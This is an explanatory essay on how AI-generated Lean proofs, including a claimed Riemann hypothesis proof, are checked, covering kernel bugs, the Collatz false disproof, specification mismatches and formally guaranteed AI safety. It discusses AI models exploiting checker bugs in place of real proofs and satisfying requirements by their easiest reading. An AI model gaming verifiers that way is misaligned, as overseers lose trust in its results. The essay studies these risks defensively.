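Much of the 35-fold difference between Wiles's pages and the group theorists' probably comes from how much background they include, rather than how dense they are. Wiles could cite decades of earlier work in a few words, but a formal proof must include everything that Mathlib does not already contain. The 15,000 pages on finite simple groups include far more of the theory they depend on.

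The factor is therefore a bad way to guess how long a human version of a formal proof would be. Jay estimated that the compact Riemann proof corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages, using the ratio of lines to pages in Alpöge's original. That estimate used a page count of 250,000, which turned out to be a joke. Landymore puts the true length at 60,000 pages, which would lower the estimate to about 310 pages. The ratio for the classification would give 26 pages, which is hard to believe.

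### Versions for human readers

Several people have tried to write the Riemann proof in a form that mathematicians can read. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the original into 14 components and outlines the argument in three steps. First, arithmetic gives a one-sided bound on certain sums over primes. Second, this bound rules out zeros of the zeta function to the right of the critical line. Third, symmetry rules out zeros to the left. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which the outline does not prove.

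Rubinstein's 265-page working draft, written with three AI systems, goes into much more detail. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it fully proves. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on December 2, gives a short derivation but does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Both papers make the surrounding argument much easier to follow, but readers still have to go to the Lean code to check the hard part.

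*The Riemann Handbook*, by the GitHub user tamnd, is a more ambitious attempt that presents the original Lean proof as written mathematics. Experts need to read even a complete write-up before anyone else can rely on it as a human check. When Sernau released the shortened proof, he warned that no mathematician had read it through. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

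An expert who checked one line of Lean a minute, forty hours a week, would need about 140 years for the original and about 32 weeks for the compact edition. The readable edition's 300,000 lines of code would take nearly two and a half years, although its explanations might make each line quicker to follow. Now that the proof has been cut 200-fold, a single specialist who already accepts Mathlib could check it. That could be good enough for a theorem that will still matter in a century, but a reviewer who has a month to decide whether an AI system is safe to release would have to divide up the work or trust a machine to check it.

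## How a seventeen-million-line proof was checked by machine

A proof assistant is a large program, but only mistakes in its kernel, the part that accepts or rejects each step, can let a false theorem through. The case for believing Alpöge's 17-million-line proof rested largely on Lean's kernel, which had accepted a bogus disproof of a famous conjecture four months before he released the proof.

### One line of Lean

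A complete theorem in Lean can fit on one line:

`example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`

The statement comes before `:=`, and the instruction for proving it comes after. The instruction `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The rule applies even though "1 + 1" and "2" are different expressions, because of how Lean defines numbers and addition. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: n + 0 is n, and n + S(m) is S(n + m).

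From this line, Lean's software builds a proof object, an expression that spells out every detail of the proof. The kernel checks the object by working out both sides of the equation:

1. 1 + 1 is S(0) + S(0).
2. By the second rule, this is S(S(0) + 0).
3. By the first rule, this is S(S(0)), which is 2.

The two sides are now the same expression, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the line had been 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would have compared S(S(0)) with S(S(S(0))) and rejected it.

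For harder theorems, programs called tactics search for the proof object, and an AI system may write the code that runs them. None of this software has to be reliable. A tactic can guess at random, because the kernel rejects the object that a wrong guess produces.

In everyday work, two blue ticks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the ticks are enough if the proof's author is honest, though possibly mistaken. The manual recommends much stronger checks for proofs that might be meant to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

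The ticks can be wrong even when the kernel works properly, as Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The security company found a bug in how Lean cuts up text and used it to get blue ticks beside a meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Andrew Sutherland of MIT used to compile the Riemann proof.

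The kernel is therefore only part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a check to show what it seems to show. The base also includes the compiler, the hardware, the axioms and the definitions. Most of the checks on the Riemann proof reduced how much of this base had to be trusted.

### From release to certification

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard published on the Xena blog four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria.

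The statement was the easiest part to check. Alpöge's final theorem uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on that work sixteen months earlier. The definition states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. This wording was public long before the proof, so it is unlikely that anyone chose it to make the proof easier.

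Lean then compiled the source code, which means running it, building the proof objects and passing them to the kernel. Sutherland's public record, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), shows that all 175,187 modules (Lean's term for files) had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on November 20. Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that the next person to compile them was Simon DeDeo, who had earlier worked with Viteri on why long proofs inspire confidence. By the following afternoon, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, an agreement that a faulty or doctored computer could not explain.

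Compiling a stranger's proof carries some risk, because Lean code can do anything other programs can, including delete files. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. His computer soon ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. The Riemann proof was also compiled in a sandbox, with no network connection, and Maier reports that the exported proof was identical to the first one.

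Sutherland also compared the proof's 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found that they matched byte for byte. If someone had altered the library, an argument that looked sound could have depended on a false result presented as known.

The axioms needed a separate audit. An author could add an axiom stating that the Riemann hypothesis is true and then prove the hypothesis in one line, and the kernel would accept this, because the theorem does follow from the axiom. An author can also write `sorry`, a placeholder that lets unfinished proofs compile. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and `sorry` appears in that list as an axiom of its own. For Alpöge's five main theorems, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms:

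- **Propositional extensionality:** two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Choice:** given that a collection is not empty, one can pick a member of it.
- **Soundness of quotients:** one can treat related objects as equal, as people do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

Even a complete proof from the standard axioms might prove the wrong thing. If an author replaced the zeta function with a function that always equals 1, the theorem would read the same but be trivially true, because the new function has no zeros. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that the theorem in the challenge file matches the one Alpöge's code proves.

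### Checking the exported proof

The last check was on the proof object. Volunteers exported it from Lean to a 61.6-gigabyte data file (7.7 gigabytes compressed). The file contains no code to run, so any malicious instructions in Alpöge's source files could not interfere with a program reading it. Checking the proof object also mattered because, as Maier notes, some of the source code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual preliminary checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard.

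Several people have written programs that do the same job as Lean's kernel. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in the programming language Rust, Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean, and con-leche is a newer checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Sutherland's page gave these results as of 22:05 UTC on November 20:

| Program | What it checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 |
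| nanoda | Full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Full export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel | Full export | Still running | No verdict yet |

Five modules had at first exceeded lean4lean's default step limit, and it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The copy of con-leche that came with the latest version of Lean did not support one of the proof's data types, so it declined the proof without giving a verdict. Sutherland then used a newer copy that supported that type. No checker rejected the proof.

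A thread is a stream of work that a processor runs alongside others. If nanoda kept all 80 threads busy, one thread would have needed about 37 hours for the same work. Lean's own kernel uses only one thread, so its slowness is not surprising.

The communities published their certification at 13:55 UTC on November 21, about 21 hours after Sutherland's compilation finished. They listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. But Maier wrote that the official kernel's run over the full export had not finished on the morning of November 22. The communities may have been counting the module-by-module check, or someone else's faster run. Either way, the official kernel had accepted every module, and independent kernels had accepted the export.

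### A false disproof

In July 2026, Lean's official kernel and an independent checker had both accepted a proof of a statement that does not follow from Lean's axioms. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement that can never be true. Every statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any statement.

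*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes two unrelated bugs. When a proof defined certain complicated data types, Lean's kernel failed to check one ingredient. Lean's ordinary software does check it, but a program can bypass that software and send a definition straight to the kernel. The current nanoda also checked the ingredient, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week out of date and failed to verify a name elsewhere. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept in the one place that Lean's kernel did not check.

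Two programs with unrelated bugs will rarely let the same accidental mistake through. But someone who looks for bugs can combine them in one proof, as Kumar's proof did, so a second checker protects less against deliberate cheating than against honest error. Two checkers may also be only partly independent. Carneiro had modelled lean4lean's treatment of these data types on the official kernel, and lean4lean had the same bug.

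Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan reported the kernel bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were found then because AI models had become good enough to find them. His explanation fits a separate kernel bug, fixed on July 22, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Exploiting that bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so checking a proof with comparator was still safe.

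The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledged that Comparator did not protect against the Collatz bug. Comparator could compare statements perfectly and still pass the proof to a kernel that would accept it.

AI developers might worry that a model asked for a difficult proof would instead find a bug in the proof checker's kernel. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. The checks still need to allow for it, because a model that can find such a bug on request can presumably find one unprompted.

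### Repairs

Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. They later made the kernel's checks on these data types stricter. They also set up comparator's public website to run nanoda by default, with daily updates.

Some people proposed restricting the code that authors can write so that nobody could send a bad definition to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write false compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, and the software that builds proofs is untrusted by design. The kernel has to reject bad definitions itself, in a separate process.

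Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* lists three ways to protect a kernel from mistakes: testing it, writing another one independently, and proving it correct. Testing works least well for the mistakes that matter most, because they tend to occur in situations the developer never thought of. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, makes testing more effective by running many checkers (36 by December) on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept. The exploit behind the Collatz disproof is now one of its tests.

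### Kernels with proofs of their own

Breitner thought the real solution was a checker proved never to accept a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean, and the work had already exposed one bug in the official kernel. But Carneiro had not yet proved lean4lean correct in its handling of data types, which is where the Collatz bug was.

On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it. Con-leche instead has a single proof that covers anything it could ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

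The proof relies on the fact that Lean represents every statement as a type and every proof of that statement as a member of the type. Con-leche's theorem is that whenever it accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, one can interpret every type in the collection as a set and every proof as a member of the set for the statement it proves. Under this interpretation, False is the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False.

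De Moura (2026) announced on October 15, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, that Lean would include con-leche, along with nanoda, lean4lean and another verified checker called con-ron. A single command now exports a proof and runs all four checkers on it. On the whole of Mathlib, con-leche executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

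Con-leche's proof of soundness still depends on several assumptions. One is that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program makes no relevant mistakes. Con-ron reduces this risk. It is a Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that the two use the same method, so a compiler bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust in compatible ways to go undetected. Another assumption is that the hardware works correctly, which running the check on different machines helps confirm.

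The guarantee is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. If that proof contains a mistake that a bug in the official kernel let through, the guarantee fails. This seems unlikely, and running the proof through other checkers would make it less likely still.

The last assumption is that set theory is consistent. Con-leche's proof needs the usual axioms of set theory plus some inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets whose existence those axioms cannot prove. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if set theory with infinitely many of these cardinals is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Mamino (2026) proves with Lorenzo Bresolin that Lean and this set theory also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

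This covers at least one equivalent form of the Riemann hypothesis, Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a whole number's divisors can be. Maier reports that volunteers derived it from Alpöge's proof and that the result passed a complete run of comparator. So anyone who accepts the set theory has no separate reason to worry about Lean's logic in this case.

### The dispute over independent checkers

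Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz episode. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He argued that storing huge proof objects for a second program to check is like towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. In the Collatz episode, both the kernel and the independent checker failed.

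Two days later, on August 1, de Moura reported contrary evidence. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes. It found several, which took six fixes, and nanoda caught every one. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would also have stopped the Collatz disproof.

Paulson's claim may still be true as he stated it, because Selsam was deliberately looking for holes, and catching those is different from stopping a false theorem that someone had put forward in earnest. But kernel errors are so rare that there have been few chances for that to happen, so I don't expect the historical record to help much in deciding how to check a proof now. De Moura's evidence is more relevant because it shows how nanoda handles known holes, though it doesn't cover undiscovered mistakes that both programs share.

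Paulson makes a stronger case about why the kernel had a bug. Lean's kernel has complicated data types built in, whereas Isabelle and its relatives derive such types from a few simple principles. The derivations are laborious, but they happen outside the kernel, so a mistake in one cannot make the system accept a contradiction. Paulson says Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though far fewer than some other systems.

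Lean's history supports Paulson. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers added several features to the kernel, mainly for speed, including the kind of data type behind the Collatz bug, and these additions introduced some soundness bugs. The developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic. Breitner has also written a tool that constructs all of Lean's data types from five basic ones, much as Paulson recommends.

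Storing proof objects has an advantage that Paulson's comparison to a spare car leaves out. Without them, repeating a check normally means running the author's code again. The Riemann export is 61.6 gigabytes of inert data, which a sceptic can check with an independently written program, without running any of the author's code.

### Repeating the check

Sutherland's page explains how to do this. A reader downloads the exported proof and the challenge, confirms that their digital fingerprints match the published ones, and runs comparator, without recompiling the source code. The full procedure needs about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Con-leche alone needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. It takes about two minutes to build and less than four to run on 64 threads. That is too much for most laptops, but many universities have machines that can handle it, and cloud companies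 rent them by the hour. The 76,000-line version should need less.

Being able to repeat the check is useful here because Claude was involved at so many stages. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Anthropic's Claude Code to run his checks. Someone who distrusts all of this can run nanoda, which Bailey developed separately, on their own machine.

Most people could not run such checks on much larger proofs. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines of Lean and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current method of exporting proofs will not work at that size. If the requirements grew in proportion, a billion-line proof would produce an export of about 3.5 terabytes, and con-leche would need nearly 3 terabytes of memory. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

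On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, an expert in the field, had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it and reported them to Vakil. Readers had to follow Masullo's reasoning to judge his proof. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of his own, but this didn't affect whether the checkers accepted it. If a developer's safety argument included a formal proof, a regulator with a large enough computer could check that part in the same way, without trusting the developer.

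## Whether the proved statement is the claim that matters

A proof checker can show that a statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to decide whether it is the right statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) treats this as an advantage, because experts cannot keep up with AI-written arguments by reading them, whereas with a formal proof people only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. According to the Lean manual, the proof checker's result is meaningful only to someone who believes that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

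Checking that the proved statement is the claim that matters was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had put the definition into Mathlib long before anyone had a proof. It is harder for theorems that need new definitions, and for claims about software or AI systems it can be harder than the proof itself.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard gives this Lean version on Xena:

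`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean compiles it.

This mistake would do little damage, because anyone who tried to prove the statement would get stuck and eventually notice the zero. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to catch. If the author had typed "n ≥ 3 and n ≤ 2" as the condition, no number would meet it. The statement would be true for that reason alone, and Lean would accept a very short proof. Any reader would notice the contradiction in a single line, but might miss it if the two conditions were in different files.

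Some statements depend on many files. Mathlib lacks several of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture, a conjecture in geometry, so the Lean statement that Buzzard describes needs more than 10,000 lines of extra code. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, although only the definitions, about 5,600 lines, are crucial.

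Buzzard thinks that by far the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense because, if a faulty definition had put some other group in the Monster's place, the real Monster would be a simple group missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no proof of it would exist. But a proof would not reveal an extra entry if the theorem claims only that every finite simple group is on the list, since adding a group that doesn't belong there would leave the theorem true.

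Although a successful proof is good evidence that a statement is not too strong, it provides no evidence that the statement is strong enough. A developer who wants to show that a system is safe is unlikely to complain that a claim was too easy to prove, so reviewers should look mainly for statements that are too weak.

Sometimes the formal statement is about a different result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, according to Xena, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who assumed that a paper with Lean code had its main theorem checked in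 Lean would have been wrong about one time in eight.

### The wrong Navier–Stokes problem

Even a formal statement that matches the official wording may not be the claim people wanted proved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether the flow can ever become infinitely fast at some point. OpenAI announced a solution on September 8, 2026, with its results fully written out in Lean, as *Navier-Stokes and Lean* noted the next day. In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest, then a smoothly varying external force acts on it and its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

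Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem as written, because the official statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, has an option that allows an external force. Most experts had been thinking about fluids without one. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett. On September 18, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a force.

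The logic and the translation into Lean contained no mistakes. The official wording had been public for 26 years, and specialists had studied it with a million dollars at stake, yet few had considered that the answer might depend on the force. A company's safety requirement gets much less scrutiny before somebody tries to satisfy it. An AI system trying to satisfy it may well find the easiest reading, which is roughly what happened here.

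### The prose beside the proof

Most people who want to understand OpenAI's solution will read the prose version, not the Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof may give those readers no reason to trust the prose.

One of their examples is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that neither factor is ever negative. At x = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof of the theorem, but the argument they had supplied was still wrong.

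This happens because AI systems usually translate a proof by writing a Lean version, checking whether Lean accepts it, and revising it until Lean does. This process doesn't require the system to keep the original reasoning. If the original proof is wrong, the system can finish only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found two places where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code differ. They say they are not claiming the prose is wrong. One difference is in a lemma about solving for a function φ, given its rate of change F in a fixed direction. To control m derivatives of φ, the prose version requires control of m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version requires m + 5. The prose version is therefore stronger than the one checked in Lean.

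The stronger claim is correct, and the reason is short enough to check by hand. Split F into waves, each with a frequency k, which here is a pair of whole numbers. The argument then has four steps:

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾.
2. Solving for φ multiplies this by at most a constant times 1 + |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times |k|ᵐ, which leaves (1 + |k|)⁻³.
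4. With two-dimensional frequencies, such terms have a finite sum whenever the power is greater than 2, so a power of 3 is enough.

The Lean code uses one more derivative than it needs and gets a power of 4. This is harmless, because the code applies the lemma only to functions with derivatives of every order.

The other difference is in the argument that two solutions to the same problem must be identical. The prose cites a published theorem about certain operators. The Lean code uses a simpler fact about the same operators and reaches a different bound, and neither bound clearly implies the other. Lean has confirmed the conclusion, but an expert would have to check the prose argument separately.

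### How much the mismatch matters

Bastounis and colleagues are right that a valid Lean proof does not show that every line of the accompanying prose is correct. But knowing that a theorem is true makes its prose proof somewhat more credible, since an argument for a true conclusion may be repairable. In this case there is human evidence too. Lei and Ren (2026) began a readable account of OpenAI's argument in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and completed it in November with *Part II*. They claim no original mathematical contribution.

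Lei and Ren changed parts of the proof, however. OpenAI's construction starts from a background flow that almost solves the equations and adds small, rapidly oscillating flows to cancel the error. At one step OpenAI cancels only the leading part of a term, while Lei and Ren cancel all of it. They also recalculate the pressure only once in each round of corrections, without OpenAI's intermediate recalculations. Two specialists who rebuilt the argument in this much detail would probably have noticed if its central idea did not work. But because they changed parts of it, they do not vouch for every line of OpenAI's version. Another paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), keeps two of OpenAI's ideas and still runs to more than 110 pages.

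Avigad and colleagues wrote in October that there seemed to be little doubt about the result, although they found most of the prose incomprehensible. Someone who only needed to know whether the theorem was true could ignore the prose.

Safety decisions are less simple because the person making them will usually read the prose. Suppose a developer reports that a monitor catches 99 percent of attacks, while the accompanying formal proof establishes only 95 percent. The proof is valid, but the release decision may depend on the unproved four percentage points. OpenAI's stronger claim happened to be true, but a reader could not have known this from the Lean check.

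Finding such gaps may be getting faster. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare passages of the Navier–Stokes paper with the code, it found each difference in a little over three minutes. They describe checking by hand as delicate and very time-consuming, but AI checks cannot yet replace it. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It had relied mainly on AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, went through those formalizations and could not find one without a fatal error.

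### Undefined numbers and default values

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. In their example, an author defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then r does not exist and there is nothing to translate. Deciding this for all such equations is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which is already impossible.

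Like Yao's theorem about perfectly safe policies, this result rules out only a method that works in every case. A translator could do what a good human editor would do, and write "if such an n exists" into the statement or ask the author to prove that it does.

The example also shows a more practical problem. For the equation x + y = n, a solution always exists, because x can be n and y can be 0, so no n meets the definition and r does not exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the proof goes through.

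Lean treats any number divided by zero as zero, one of many defaults that make ordinary proofs more convenient. Suppose a company specifies that the average severity of reported harms must stay below 1, and defines the average as total severity divided by the number of reports. A system with no reports then meets the requirement, even if the company never gave anyone a way to report harm.

### What verified software has proved

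Programmers have been proving properties of software in real use for decades, and their record shows where such proofs fail. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C never do anything the specification forbids, which means, for example, that the kernel never crashes.

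The specification has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the program. It is easier to read than the C code because it describes what the kernel does and leaves out most of the detail about how. But somebody still has to read it and decide whether they want a kernel that behaves that way.

The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code were correct. Later researchers removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled program directly, but they still had to trust the hardware. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The attack relied on timing details that the seL4 proofs do not model. The theorems remained true, but seL4 needed a workaround on the affected processors.

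CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy, translates C programs into processor instructions. Leroy proved with Coq that if the C program has a well-defined meaning, the compiled program behaves in a way that this meaning allows. The proof assumes that Leroy's formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are accurate. It originally left out some of what CompCert does before and after the main translation.

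Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, and compared the results from different compilers. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

CompCert's wrong code came from errors outside its proof. Six of the bugs were in the part that reads C programs, which Leroy had not verified. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true because the part in brackets is always 0 or 1. CompCert compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, so it evaluated the expression as false. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was correct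 for the processor as described, but the real one could not run the instruction. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, caught the mistake.

In the verified parts of CompCert, Yang and colleagues found none of the optimization errors that they found in every other compiler they tested. Leroy extended the proof to cover some of the code that had failed, and about six processor-years of further testing found no case where the new version produced wrong code. Random tests cannot show that no bugs remain, but the same tests had found errors in all the other compilers.

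### Where the remaining bugs were

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results:

| Where the bug was | Number |
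|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Most of the eleven connecting bugs came from wrong assumptions about the system's environment, such as how large a message the operating system would handle. One of the tool bugs let a system pass verification because the proving software had crashed.

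The specification of one system, IronFleet, did not require it to carry out each request only once. IronFleet's program did prevent repeats, but a programmer could have deleted the code that did so without invalidating the proof. If a banking system lacked such code, a customer who retried a payment that seemed to have failed might pay twice, and the software would still meet a specification like IronFleet's.

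The verified code held up well in both CompCert and the distributed systems, and most of the failures were in places a reviewer could have listed beforehand by asking what the proof assumed. This helps a lot with long arguments, because the assumptions are usually much shorter than the proof. But an expert can describe precisely what each of these programs should do. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of a program, and programmers largely agree on what C programs mean. There is no comparable description of what a general-purpose chatbot should do.

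### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach needs three things:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **Specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a method that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is accurate. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out.

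Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir, and the specification is that the water never rises above 20 metres. According to the world model, the level never rises by more than 0.2 metres in an hour, and it always falls while the gates are fully open. Engineers add an override that measures the level every hour and, if it is above 19.5 metres, keeps the gates fully open until the next measurement. After a measurement of 19.5 metres or lower, the water can reach at most 19.7 metres before the next one, and after a higher measurement it falls. So if the level starts at or below 19.5 metres, it never passes 19.7, whatever the AI system does the rest of the time.

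Anyone can check this proof, but a record storm could still raise the water faster than the model allows, or a gate could jam. The override might also release enough water to flood a village downstream without violating the specification, which covers only the level of the reservoir.

### The objection that the world resists specification

Critics of the approach focus on the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model and measurements behind it. The threats people worry about most involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in nearly enough detail.

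Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee is relative to the model. They reply that the model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as what happens is among the possibilities it allows. In the reservoir example, engineers who worry about storms could assume that the water may rise by 0.6 metres in an hour, and lower the override to 19.4 metres. The specification would still hold, though the reservoir would store slightly less water. This reply works well when extra caution requires only a small sacrifice. But if the engineers allow for storms that could outpace fully open gates, no override can guarantee the level, so they can no longer prove the specification.

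They also suggest monitoring the world for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a simpler and safer controller if any appear. That could work for a reservoir, where the water takes hours to rise and engineers know how to respond safely. It would help much less with a chatbot that has just explained how to make a weapon, because the user already has the answer.

People also disagree about what counts as harm, which makes a specification hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification can cover a few definite dangers in one limited setting without capturing everything people value. The limit of 20 metres is an example. Some researchers have also tried to define harm in general. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Dalrymple's co-author Joseph Halpern propose that, roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse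 for them than some default.

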